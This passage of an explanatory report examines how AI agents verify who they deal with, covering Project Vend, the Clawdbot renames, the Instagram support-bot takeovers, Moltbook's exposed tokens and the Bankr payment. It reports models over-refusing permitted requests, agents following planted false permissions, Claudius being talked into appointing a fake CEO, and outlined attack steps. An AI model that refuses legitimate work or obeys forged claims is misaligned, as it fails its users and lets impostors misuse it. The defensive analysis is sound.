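In the few remaining pairs, the model got both cases wrong. The first row reproduces what OpenClaw gives its model. With that input, the two cases look identical, so a model can pass only by chance. The researchers calculated the last row by assuming that code outside the model stopped every forbidden action.

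Results varied widely between models. With labels and permissions, GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of permitted ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of permitted requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. In 22% of the failures on permitted requests that the team examined, the model refused, citing the sensitivity of the material, without mentioning who had asked or what they were allowed to do.

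In a smaller test that more closely resembles what happened to Ash, the researchers put a false author label or a false grant of permission inside a document, and the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did. The tests date from April and May 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Project Vend: real accounts and false claims

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small office shop and took requests over Slack. Anthropic staff have spent months trying to talk the agent out of its money. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that employees had persuaded it to give them discounts and free goods in the first phase.

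In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager and let staff vote on the manager's name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without offering any evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The people overseeing the experiment had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the AI manager they had chosen.

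In the episode Anthropic calls "Imposter CEO", someone lied about how other people had voted. Anthropic's account doesn't mention anyone using a false name. Every Slack ID would have matched if Claudius had checked, and it could still have appointed Mihir. Claudius needed to count the votes itself and to know that a vote on a name couldn't choose a chief executive.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal went further when Anthropic let them run the shop in their newsroom. They used fabricated PDFs and fake board minutes to get Seymour Cash sidelined, according to a summary by Particle News. The reporters call this a "boardroom coup" in the Journal's account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They also got Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. These are anecdotes about Claude models from 2025, with no count of failed attempts.

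### Whether the model or the code should check

The case for putting the check in code is that code can't be persuaded to skip it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may fully control what any agent's model writes, and relies on the surrounding infrastructure to enforce permissions. Siu and colleagues also want these checks in the software around the model, and Abbas and Xu argue that nothing said in a conversation should create or change a user's verified identity. Shapira and colleagues point out that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can't reliably tell whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it.

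But code only applies the rule it is given. OpenClaw's allowlists were code, and they let strangers in because the rule compared names. *Delegation Without Trust* acknowledges that its protections depend on sound identity checks. Some rules are also hard to write. A program can easily look up whether a user may send a file, but to block the outsider's memo it would have to track which document led the model to send the file. Code also can't make a model act. In Siu and colleagues' results, 37% of permitted requests were left undone even with perfect blocking.

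A model can notice things that no rule covers. Shapira asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the two agents later discussed the requests, Doug pointed out that Shapira was approaching them both the same way, starting with ordinary research talk, then asking them to list files, then asking them to move one. Mira agreed to stop complying. An ID check wouldn't have helped, because Shapira was writing under her own name.

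A supervising model doesn't give the same protection as code. Seymour Cash was supposed to restrain Claudius, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Anthropic notes that the two shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. A simpler restriction kept Claudius away from the payment interface, so it had to go through a human before buying anything.

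The two approaches can work together if the code sets the limits and the model can only tighten them. Ash's software would compare the sender's user ID with Chris's before allowing a shutdown or a change to the instruction files. According to Siu and colleagues, OpenClaw already checks whether a sender is the owner but uses the answer only to restrict certain tools. The model could still question an odd order from the real Chris, such as one to erase its entire memory. The false Chris would have failed the ID check however convincing the messages were. If the real Chris lost his Discord account, he would also fail the check, but he could log in to the virtual machine and enter a new ID.

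## The Clawdbot rename: released usernames claimed by strangers

The researcher who fooled Ash copied a name that its real owner was still using. The software that Ash ran on was still called Clawdbot on 27 January 2026, when its creator, Peter Steinberger, gave up his usernames for it. Strangers had been waiting for him to do so and claimed them within seconds.

### Five seconds on X

Anthropic emailed Steinberger asking him to change the name Clawdbot, a play on Claude. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls that the first email was friendly and that he asked for two days because he needed matching domains, handles and package names. In a second email, he learned that the lawyers were getting uneasy. The documentation for Moltbot, the project's next name, gives a shorter timeline in which Anthropic's email arrived at 5am and Steinberger settled on "moltbot"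 by 6:14. The 5am email may have been the second one.

Steinberger planned to keep strangers from claiming the old X handle, @clawdbot. He had the project's account open in one browser window and an empty account in another, so that he could rename the first and immediately give the old name to the second. Someone else claimed it in the about five seconds he needed to move the mouse across and click. According to Moltbot's documentation, automated bots claimed the name, and the new holder immediately posted a cryptocurrency wallet address. Steinberger says the account went on to promote tokens and distribute malware.

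He had more or less followed X's official procedure. *Help with common username issues* tells people who want to move a username between their own accounts to change it on the first account, then log into the second and claim it there. It warns that the name "returns to general circulation" in the meantime, but offers no way to reserve it.

On GitHub, Steinberger renamed his personal account by mistake. When he noticed about 30 seconds later, someone had already claimed his old username, steipete, and was using it to distribute malware. On npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, he had reserved the new account name but not the main package name, and someone claimed the package name during the minute or so his upload took.

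Reports disagree about which GitHub account lost its name. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) says it was the organisation, the shared account that holds the project's code. Steinberger's post at the time said only that he had "messed up the GitHub rename", which fits either account. His personal account is better supported, because he describes it that way in the interview, Moltbot's documentation agrees, and It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* reports that he got his own username back.

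Friends at GitHub and X helped Steinberger recover the names. GitHub's staff needed a few hours, partly because of bugs in the platform, and X's needed about a day. Someone without such friends would have had a harder time. GitHub considers requests to release a taken username only if they involve a trademark, and X's *Username squatting policy* makes the same exception. Steinberger would have struggled to claim a trademark in "clawdbot", because he was giving up the name over someone else's trademark.

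Meanwhile a token named after Clawd, but unconnected to Steinberger, reached a market value of about $16 million. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reported soon afterwards that its price had fallen 96% in 24 hours. Market value is the latest price times the number of tokens, so the $16 million doesn't measure buyers' losses. It's unclear how much the stolen handle contributed, because Steinberger says people were already promoting tokens linked to the project, and pressing him to claim fees from them, before he renamed anything.

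### What still leads to an old handle

X keeps followers, direct messages and replies with an account when its handle changes, so the project kept them after the rename. The stranger who took @clawdbot got the traffic from every place where someone had written down the old name, such as news articles, installation guides and agents' notes. Steinberger had expected some automatic forwarding from the old handle, but there was none.

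GitHub forwards more, but it can't redirect an @mention of an old username, so a programmer who writes "@steipete, please check this" may notify the new holder. Links to the old profile page stop working until someone claims the name.

Old usernames also stay in configuration files. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists the people responsible for each part of a project, and users have to correct the file themselves after a rename. A stranger who claims a listed name still can't change the code, because GitHub grants that permission to accounts separately. GitHub also displays an error if the file lists someone who lacks that permission.

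GitHub offers programmers substitute email addresses so they can keep their real ones private. Older addresses contain only the username, while newer ones begin with the account's numeric ID. Because of that ID, GitHub still credits programmers after a rename for work they submitted under a newer address, but not for work submitted under an older one.

### An agent that remembered @clawdbot

Suppose that in mid-January a user told an agent to follow @clawdbot for security notices and to donate $50 a month to whatever address the project posted there. An agent that saved the handle would have found a wallet address there on 27 January and paid the stranger who had claimed it. No source reports that this happened. Comparing the name character by character, which exposes a lookalike, would not have caught the problem because the handle was the same.

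Fetching the profile again wouldn't have helped either. That fixes an outdated copy of the right account's profile, but here the handle itself was outdated. The agent would have requested the profile for @clawdbot, and X would have returned an accurate, current record of the stranger's account.

An agent that looked up the project by account ID would have found the same account under its new handle. An agent that had saved only the handle might still have noticed that the project's earlier posts were missing. A saved link to one of those posts would have been more useful, because posts stay with the account that published them.

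The agent might have stopped again after X returned the name. If @clawdbot went to the empty account, as Steinberger had planned, the name would have been attached to a different account ID from the project's original one. Stopping would be reasonable even though the holder was now legitimate, since the agent couldn't tell a placeholder account from a second squatter's. The user could find out who held the name by asking the project through another channel.

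The project's documentation could mislead an agent trying to work out what happened. The current version, on OpenClaw's site, has the new name in place of the old one, probably because someone replaced it throughout the text. The agent would therefore read that bots took @openclaw on 27 January and, further down, that the project secured @openclaw on 30 January. If it read only the first passage, it could conclude that a squatter held the project's real account.

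### What platforms do with released names

The four platforms on which the earlier cases took place handle released names differently:

| Platform | When someone else can claim a released name | How a name already in use can change hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Immediately | Trademark complaint; X sells or reassigns inactive handles, but users may not sell theirs |
| GitHub | Immediately, except for some repository and container names | Trademark complaint; no sales |
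| Telegram | After about 15 to 30 minutes, according to an unofficial source | Sale or auction; a request based on holding the same name elsewhere |
| Discord | No published period; users report about a day | Discord advises trademark holders to build their brand around a server instead |

The Discord figure comes from two threads on its support forum, *Can't swap username to other account* and *When the username is changed, how long does it take*. A commenter in the second thread had also seen reports of 14 days. The Telegram figure comes from Telegram Info's *Telegram learned to protect username from theft*, an undated article on an independent site. According to the article, the previous holder can take the name back during the waiting period, while anyone else who tries gets a message to try later.

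A wait of 15 minutes would have given Steinberger ample time to correct both mistakes. When users get a new handle through X's marketplace, X already freezes their previous one "for a period of time", but ordinary users who change their names don't get this protection.

But a short wait doesn't protect an agent that consults its notes a month later. Such an agent is safe only if nobody can ever reuse the name. GitHub comes closest, because it permanently retires some combinations of owner and repository name, though the username itself remains available. Besides the rule about 100 clones, it retires a combination if the repository had more than 100 uses in GitHub's automation service in the week before the rename, or if the account offers a tool on GitHub's marketplace. It also retires the names of public container images (packaged programs that are ready to run) with more than 5,000 downloads.

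Owners often protect an old name by keeping it on a spare account, as Steinberger tried to do. X's squatting policy seems to allow this, because X doesn't normally count an account with no posts, no picture and no intent to mislead as squatting. GitHub forbids users to reserve account names or hold them inactively, so an owner who strictly follows its rules has to leave the old name where a stranger can claim it.

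Under Telegram's rules, someone who loses a username on another platform could lose it on Telegram too. Telegram offers to help people get a basic username that is already taken if they hold the same name on at least two of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. A squatter who claimed a released handle on Twitter and registered the same name on Instagram would meet that condition, unless Telegram checks further.

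A Telegram username can also pass to a stranger even if its holder makes no mistake. Telegram lets people send anonymous offers to the holder of a username, and the first bid on a listed name starts a seven-day auction. When Telegram opened this market in 2022, it took back some existing usernames to sell them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Telegram repossesses usernames so they can sell them as NFTs*. The name Amazon sold for about $425,000 and FIFA for about $972,000, with no sign that the buyers were connected to either organisation.

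### The second rename

Steinberger disliked the name Moltbot and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. This time he planned in secret. He and several contributors listed the names they would need, invented decoys and watched X for any mention of the real choice. He paid $10,000 for a business account so that he could claim @openclaw, which someone had registered but not used since 2016. The move took three hours and nearly all of it worked, although someone copied the project's website to distribute malware.

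Steinberger says he had to give the old domains to Anthropic and wasn't allowed to redirect them to the new site, so they would lead to an error page. He worries that people will then search for the project and find malicious copies. For an agent, an error page is safer than a stranger's page, as long as the agent reports the error instead of searching for a substitute and Anthropic keeps renewing the domains so that strangers can't register them.

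### Repositories, domains and phone numbers

In other cases, someone claimed the old name years after the rename. Discoursehosting, a company that hosts forums running the Discourse software, renamed itself Communiteq in 2019. GitHub redirected requests for its plugins to the new address, so forum owners had no reason to update their settings. Someone later created a repository under the old name, which cancelled the redirect, and put unrelated code in it. *Plugin repository hijacked*, a thread on Discourse's own forum, describes how this affected forums that still used the old address. The company advised everyone to replace the old name in all their plugin addresses.

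Programmers call this repojacking. In 2023, Aqua Security, a cloud security company, checked 1.25 million repository names that had been active in June 2019 and found that an attacker could claim 36,983 of them, or about 3%. GitHub's retirement of popular names has sometimes failed to prevent this. Checkmarx, another security company, found a flaw that let attackers get around it, which GitHub then fixed. Earlier the same year, an attacker had used a similar flaw to hijack PHP packages with millions of downloads.

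Internet domains expire unless someone keeps paying for them, and whoever buys one next can create any email address under it. Truffle Security showed what follows from this in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (2025):

1. A start-up uses Google for its email, and its staff sign in to other services through Google.
2. The start-up closes and its domain expires, but nobody deletes the accounts at the other services.
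3. A stranger buys the domain, opens a new Google account for it and recreates a former employee's email address.
4. The stranger chooses "Sign in with Google" at one of those services. Google truthfully confirms that he controls the address.
5. The service finds the address in its records and opens the former employee's account.

Truffle Security's founder, Dylan Ayrey, bought one such domain and got into the old company's accounts at Slack, Zoom and ChatGPT, as well as a personnel system that held tax documents and social security numbers. He counted more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale. The same risk applies wherever a domain serves as a name. On the social network Bluesky, for example, a domain can be a username.

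The standard behind such logins, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2014), already has a rule against this. When a company such as Google tells a service who has logged in, it sends a signed message that includes an issuer, the company vouching for the user, and a subject, the ID that the issuer has given the user. An issuer may never give the same subject ID to anyone else, but it may let a different person have the same email address later. The standard therefore makes issuer and subject together the only identifier on which a service can rely. The service needs both because two issuers could use the same ID for different people.

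A service that followed this rule would have refused to open the old account, because the email address matched but the subject ID didn't. Google recommended this rule in response to Ayrey's findings. Ayrey objected that the ID isn't always stable. An engineer at a large technology company had told him that it changed in about 0.04% of Google logins. If that second-hand figure is right, the rule could lock many legitimate users out of a busy service. The service could ask those users for further proof instead of falling back on the email address.

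The rule also applies to chat platforms, where the platform is the issuer and the account ID is the subject. An agent should save "Telegram, 987654321" rather than the number alone, because another platform may have given the same number to someone else. It can keep the handle too, but only as a label. The OpenClaw adapter that accepted Telegram usernames had the same flaw as the services that matched email addresses.

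Carriers routinely reassign phone numbers to new customers. In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States*, Lee and Narayanan (2021) examined 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new customers. They found that 171 were still linked to someone's account at a popular website, where the next customer might be able to reset the password by text message. They also held 200 recycled numbers for a week, and 19 received sensitive messages meant for previous owners, such as login codes.

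Since 2021, American businesses have been able to query a federal database to find out whether a carrier has permanently disconnected a phone number since a given date. An agent that records when it last confirmed a contact's number could have its operator make that check before trusting a text message from it. None of the four chat platforms publishes a comparable service for usernames.

### Lookalikes that need no release

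Squatters can register variations of a name without waiting for its owner to give it up. Within days of the first rename, Malwarebytes found three domains that used the names moltbot and clawdbot, or the misspelling clawbot, with endings such as .you and .ai. It also found a copy of the code on GitHub under an unrelated account. A polished website advertised the real project's 61,500 stars as its own and named Steinberger as its author in the data that search engines read. Some of its links went to the real documentation, but its link to the code went to the copy.

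Malwarebytes found nothing malicious in the copied code, which worked just like the original, but concluded that the creators probably planned to attract users first and add malware in a later update. The false authorship makes good faith hard to believe, but the creators may have wanted only search traffic, and Malwarebytes reported no harmful update. An agent that inspected the code before installing it would have found nothing wrong. Following a link from the project's known account would have been safer, since anyone can put Steinberger's name on a website.

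*Username Squatting on Online Social Networks* (Lepipas, Borovykh and Demetriou, 2024) used a program to generate hundreds of thousands of variations on celebrities' usernames and check which ones existed on X. X had suspended thousands of them, but tens of thousands were still active and probably run by bots, and many of these also copied the celebrity's picture or display name. People had mentioned the lookalikes by mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and X's search sometimes ranked them above the real accounts. Celebrities attract more imitators than a typical supplier does, so these counts are a poor guide to how often an agent would encounter a lookalike account.

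People can make the same mistake when typing the handle they want an agent to trust. If a user misspells @supplier and the agent looks up the account ID of whoever holds the misspelled name, every later check will confirm the wrong account.

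## Instagram and Moltbook: takeovers that leave the account ID unchanged

Checking a stored account ID would have exposed the stranger who claimed @clawdbot, but it can't expose an account takeover, because the thief uses the real account. In 2026, both Instagram and Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, made takeovers easy. Strangers got Meta's automated support system to send them password reset links for other people's Instagram accounts, and Moltbook left the secret tokens of about 1.5 million agents where anyone could copy them.

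### How strangers got into Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was giving all Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Instagram had a reputation for poor human support, and a locked-out owner could spend weeks writing to an automated ticketing system.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which pro-Iranian hackers showed how they used the assistant. In outline:

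1. The attacker connected through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, so that he seemed to be near the owner's home town.
2. He asked to reset the account's password and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. He gave the account's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address, which was his own.
4. The system sent a one-time code to that address.
5. He used the code to set a new password.

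The attackers got into the accounts of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They briefly posted pro-Iranian images on the White House and Space Force accounts. They also said they had taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, and SecurityWeek mentions reports that thieves sold many high-profile accounts on the dark web. If so, control of those accounts passed from owner to thief to buyer while each account ID stayed the same.

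### A persuaded chatbot or a missing comparison

Press reports described a chatbot that handed over accounts because someone asked. Meta disagreed in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, writing that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blaming a bug in a separate code path. That code should have rejected the request if the address the requester gave differed from the one on file. Instead, the system sent the reset link to the new address.

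Both explanations can be true, since they agree on what the attacker typed and differ on what should have stopped him. The message that 404 Media quotes supports Meta's version. It begins "Just link my new email address" and contains no forged document or clever argument, so the attacker barely tried to persuade the assistant. A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but the system still would not have compared the addresses. Meta has an interest in defending its AI product, but its explanation fits its promise to fix the address check before bringing the tool back.

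Still, Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is too generous. Meta let an assistant that talks to unidentified strangers start a password reset, and a single faulty check was enough to give the account away. Human support staff can also fall for such requests, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security. Code should do this check, whether a person or a model handles the conversation, because a program can compare two email addresses exactly.

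### Which accounts were exposed

Early reports also disagreed about two-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. In *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that changing the email address let the hackers complete this step. According to the breach notice, they could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers said their method failed against every account that had it. The claim that they could complete this step may have come from confusing the one-time code in the recovery process with the second factor at login.

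A stranger could apparently still reset a protected account's password, though he couldn't then log in. The owner might find that the old password no longer worked. Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, reported this problem, but it isn't clear whether she had two-factor authentication or whether anyone got into her account.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports "at least 20,225" compromised accounts, but the number is better read as a maximum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta says it counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta adds that some of the people who entered these accounts may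 have been the real owners.

### What the support system and later counterparties relied on

The support system never verified who was asking. It had a username, which is public, and a location, which the attacker had faked. The code proved only that he could read messages sent to an address he had supplied. This is the same mistake as checking a stranger's signature with a public key sent in the stranger's message.

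Comparing addresses would have stopped this attack, but a support system that refuses every new address will permanently lock out owners who have lost their email account as well as their password. If it accepts other evidence, thieves will try to forge it. A strong password doesn't help, because recovery exists for people who can't supply their password. Systems based on keys face the same choice when an owner loses a key.

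People who later dealt with a hijacked account saw the right handle, the right account ID and years of genuine posts, so they couldn't tell from these that the account had been taken over.

The thief could also read the owner's direct messages. If the paying company's agent had ordered from its supplier over Instagram, a thief who took over the supplier's account could have learned the amount and date of the next invoice from the thread, then sent new bank details in the supplier's usual tone. No source reports such a fraud, and Meta says it doesn't know what personal information the intruders looked at, if any.

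In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, Meta told users that an intruder might also have reached Facebook or Threads accounts connected to their Instagram account. An agent that received the same request from the supplier's Instagram and Facebook accounts might have counted this as two confirmations when one thief had sent both.

### How an owner claimed an agent on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. To register, an agent downloaded a few files and received an API key (Kirk, 2026, *Agents run amok*). This key is a token, a secret string that the agent's software sends with each request to show which account it is acting for. Moltbook holds a copy of the key, so it isn't half of a key pair.

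The owner could then claim the agent by posting a message on X. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook". Moltbook displayed the owner's X handle on the agent's profile. Anyone who relied on that handle to identify the owner faced the same risk as the people who had written down @clawdbot.

A claim on Moltbook showed only that an X account had published certain words. According to Gizmodo's *It Turns Out 'Social Media for AI Agents' Is a Security Nightmare*, security researcher Jameson O'Reilly tricked xAI's chatbot Grok into creating and verifying a Moltbook account. Most agents lacked even this evidence, since O'Reilly counted just over 16,000 verified agents out of more than 1.5 million, or about 1%.

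When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, company executive Vishal Shah praised it in an internal message as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. By June, Moltbook's own counters showed only about 207,000 of its 2.9 million agents (7%) as verified.

### The exposed tokens

O'Reilly and the cloud security company Wiz separately discovered that Moltbook's database was open to the public. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's code contained a key for the database. This is normal with the database service Moltbook used, as long as the developer also sets rules about who may read which rows. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could access the whole database.

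Wiz found about 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services in plain text. Each agent's record held its name, permanent ID and token. One record belonged to KingMolt, an agent with 502,223 karma, the site's measure of reputation. Anyone who copied its token could post, comment and send private messages as KingMolt, with the same ID and karma.

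The record also contained a claim token and a verification code. O'Reilly said a stranger could have used these to claim any of the roughly 1.47 million unverified agents before its owner did. Moltbook would then have shown the stranger as the legitimate owner.

O'Reilly pointed out that agents read their own earlier posts and trust them. An attacker with an agent's token could therefore also have published instructions under the agent's name for it to follow on its next visit.

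Moltbook's post history was also unreliable, whereas a counterparty on Instagram could at least trust that posts from before the takeover were the owner's. For a while, anyone could edit any Moltbook post without a token, and Wiz proved this by rewriting one. Wiz therefore questioned the integrity of all posts, votes and karma from that period.

The figure of 1.5 million tokens overstates the practical danger. By 2 February only 20,894 agents had posted, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, so nearly all the tokens belonged to accounts with no history to exploit. Wiz's other figure, 88 agents for each of 17,000 human owners, may also mislead because it divides all registered agents by the number of owners on record. If O'Reilly's count is right, most agents had no verified owner.

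Moltbook's tokens worked like passwords stored in readable form. If the database had held public keys instead, publishing it would have been harmless, because nobody can sign with a public key. Kirk recommends tokens that expire quickly, which would limit how long a stolen copy works but wouldn't stop a thief who can read the database again.

### Possible takeovers and known ones

Two sets of outside researchers got into Moltbook's database and reported it, but it is much less certain that anyone used a token to impersonate an agent maliciously. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and a series of repairs closed the last known gap a little over three hours later.

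The most specific claim is that a person exploited the database to write a popular post in which an agent seemed to urge others to invent a secret language. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* (2026) reports this and attributes it to "researchers" without naming them. A simpler explanation for posts of this kind is that marketers told their own agents what to post, which doesn't require a stolen token. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, who traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed.

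Two spam campaigns also ran on 31 January, producing 7,179 posts in total. *When Agents Talk* (2026) links them to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and gives no sign that the spammers had hijacked other people's accounts. The shared date is therefore poor evidence of token theft.

The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring either. An Instagram thief changed the password, so the owner soon found the old one didn't work. Someone who copied a Moltbook token changed nothing, and the real agent could keep posting without any error. To detect the theft, the agent or its owner would have had to notice posts the agent hadn't written.

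Agents could also lose their tokens without any fault in the database. *When Agents Talk* lists posts that asked agents for their "secret API keys" or told them to run a command that used their Moltbook token. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings resembling API keys in public posts and comments by 101 agents. The scan matched patterns and didn't test whether the strings were working keys. At least one had the format of a key for Anthropic's models rather than for Moltbook.

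### Resetting every token

Replacing all the tokens would make the stolen copies useless, but it would also lock out every agent. O'Reilly warned that Moltbook couldn't send out new tokens unless it had recorded contact details for each agent's owner. Moltbook replaced the tokens anyway. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and when it came back on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

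Li used this interruption to test a method for telling which agents had a person behind their posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person's prompts make the intervals irregular. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This may be because owners who were watching their agents noticed the reset first. About three quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown never reappeared in the two weeks of data.

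After the reset, a counterparty may not know who received each new token. Moltbook could ask the owner of a claimed agent to prove control of the X account again. For an unclaimed agent, it's hard to see how Moltbook could tell the person who registered it from someone who had copied its record, since both would know the same secrets.

### Warning signs that an outsider can see

Meta advised affected users to check their login activity and recent changes to their settings, including email addresses and phone numbers. These are the best signs of a takeover, but Instagram shows them only to whoever is logged in to the account, who may be the thief. An Instagram profile can show outsiders when its owner joined, the country where the account is based and its former usernames, but a password reset changes none of these.

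| Warning sign | Can a counterparty see it? | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password reset | No | The owner forgot the password |
| New email address or phone number on the account | No | The owner changed jobs or phone company |
| Login from a new device | Not on Instagram | The owner bought a new phone |
| A second program using an agent's Moltbook token | No | The owner runs the agent on two machines |
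| Change in posting times | Yes | The owner has started to prompt the agent directly |
| Unusual tone or request | Yes | A new employee, or a new model behind an agent |
| New payment details | Yes, in the request itself | The supplier changed banks |

The encrypted messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp reveal more, because they can alert a user when a contact's encryption key changes. The key changes if somebody else registers the contact's number on another phone, but also when the contact buys a new phone or reinstalls the app, so most of these alerts are harmless.

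False alarms are a problem even for the platforms. Meta had records of every reset and still couldn't tell which of the 20,225 accounts a stranger had entered. Changes in behaviour are weaker evidence than reset records. Li classed 54.8% of the 9,838 Moltbook accounts with at least five posts as posting at irregular times, so an agent that treated irregular timing as a sign of takeover would suspect more than half of its active counterparties.

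Even a much better detector would mostly flag honest people. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 suppliers ask to change their bank details, one of them is a thief, and a detector catches 90% of thieves but wrongly flags 5% of honest suppliers. It will flag about 50 honest suppliers and probably the thief, so roughly 98% of its alarms will be false. If the agent refuses every flagged request, it will obstruct about 50 honest suppliers to stop one fraud. If it pays on every unflagged request, one thief in ten will get through. Suppliers rarely change their payment details and a mistake can be expensive, so the agent does better to confirm every such request, however normal the message looks.

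### Waiting periods

After an account recovery, a platform can send a warning to the old email address and phone number and, for the next few days, block actions that would be hard to undo, such as changing the remaining contact details or transferring the username. This gives the real owner time to object.

A delay of this kind might have protected many Instagram users, because the attackers supplied new email addresses and didn't need access to the old ones. An owner who read a warning at the old address could have cancelled the reset, though a delay wouldn't have helped people who had stopped reading that mailbox. A delay can also help a thief who already has the account, because he can keep writing to the owner's contacts while the owner waits to get it back. When Meta found out about the attacks, it immediately made every potentially affected account pass a security check before anyone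 could use it again.

A counterparty can set its own waiting period without help from the platform. The company's agent could hold any payment to a new bank account for a week while still accepting ordinary messages. This does less harm than blocking the supplier, though a supplier who really has changed banks gets paid a week late.

Waiting helps only if somebody is likely to discover the takeover in the meantime. Followers of the Obama White House account could see the pro-Iranian images at once, but a thief who wanted to redirect an invoice would avoid drawing attention. Meta took 44 days to notice the attacks. If a stranger has copied an agent's token, the real agent keeps its access and may never have a reason to complain. The agent holding the payment should therefore use the wait to ask whether the account has been taken over.

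### Checking through another channel

An out-of-band check works only if the attacker doesn't control the second channel. The agent should take the contact details from a record made before the suspicious request, such as a signed contract. A phone number in the same message as the new bank details is worthless as a check because the attacker may control it, just as the attacker controlled the email address that received the code.

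An email to the long-standing address of a supplier whose Instagram account was hijacked would probably have reached the real supplier, because the attackers bypassed that mailbox without breaking into it. A message to the supplier's connected Facebook account might have reached the thief. Checking that way would repeat Doug and Mira's mistake of checking with Andy's Discord account. Phone numbers are better but not perfect, since whoever hijacked the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account in 2024 first took over the phone number connected to it.

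The agent also shouldn't test the counterparty with questions about past dealings. Someone who steals an Instagram account could find the answers in its direct messages, and on Moltbook anyone with the database key could read the private conversations. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, warns that such messages give an impostor the familiar tone and shared details needed to be convincing. She adds that the exposed email addresses gave attackers a list of owners to target with personalised phishing, so an unexpected email from "the owner" of a Moltbook agent is weak evidence of who sent it.

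If the counterparty is an agent, the second channel should lead to its owner. For a claimed Moltbook agent, this channel could be the X account that made the claim, if that account hasn't changed hands since. The great majority of Moltbook agents had no verified owner to ask. It would be reasonable to talk to such an agent, but not to send it money based on its karma.

The accounts that resisted the Instagram attack are the best evidence that a second channel works. Krebs on Security judged that even a text message to the owner's phone, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the intruders. But a second factor protects the account at login, and neither case shows whether phoning a supplier prevents a false payment.

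A counterparty can't turn on two-factor authentication on someone else's account and usually can't see whether it is on. It also may not hear about a takeover afterwards. Meta wrote to the owners of the hijacked accounts but didn't promise in either notice to warn the people who had exchanged messages with those accounts between 17 April and 31 May. The company's agent would have learned that a stranger had controlled its supplier's account only if the supplier told it.

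## Bankr: money moved on the word of an X account

In the Instagram and Moltbook takeovers, strangers gained control of other people's accounts. An account can also send an order its holder never decided on, even when nobody has taken it over. Bankr is a bot that trades and transfers cryptocurrency for people who ask it to in ordinary language. On 4 May 2026, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, posted a reply that Bankr treated as a payment order, and cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 went to a stranger.

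### A wallet for every X account

A crypto wallet has a private key, and whoever can sign with that key can spend what the wallet holds. Bankr's users never handle theirs. Privy, the company that supplies the wallets, described the arrangement in Privy's *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025):

1. Someone mentions @bankrbot in a post on X.
2. Privy creates a wallet on its servers and ties it to that person's X account.
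3. Privy manages the wallet there and lets Bankr's AI agent make transactions on the user's behalf.

After that, the user can post an order such as "send 100 BNKR to @bankrbot on base", where BNKR is a token and Base is a blockchain. Bankr works out the details and sends the money. The user doesn't need a password or key, only the ability to post from the account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement in which Bankr's team wrote that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

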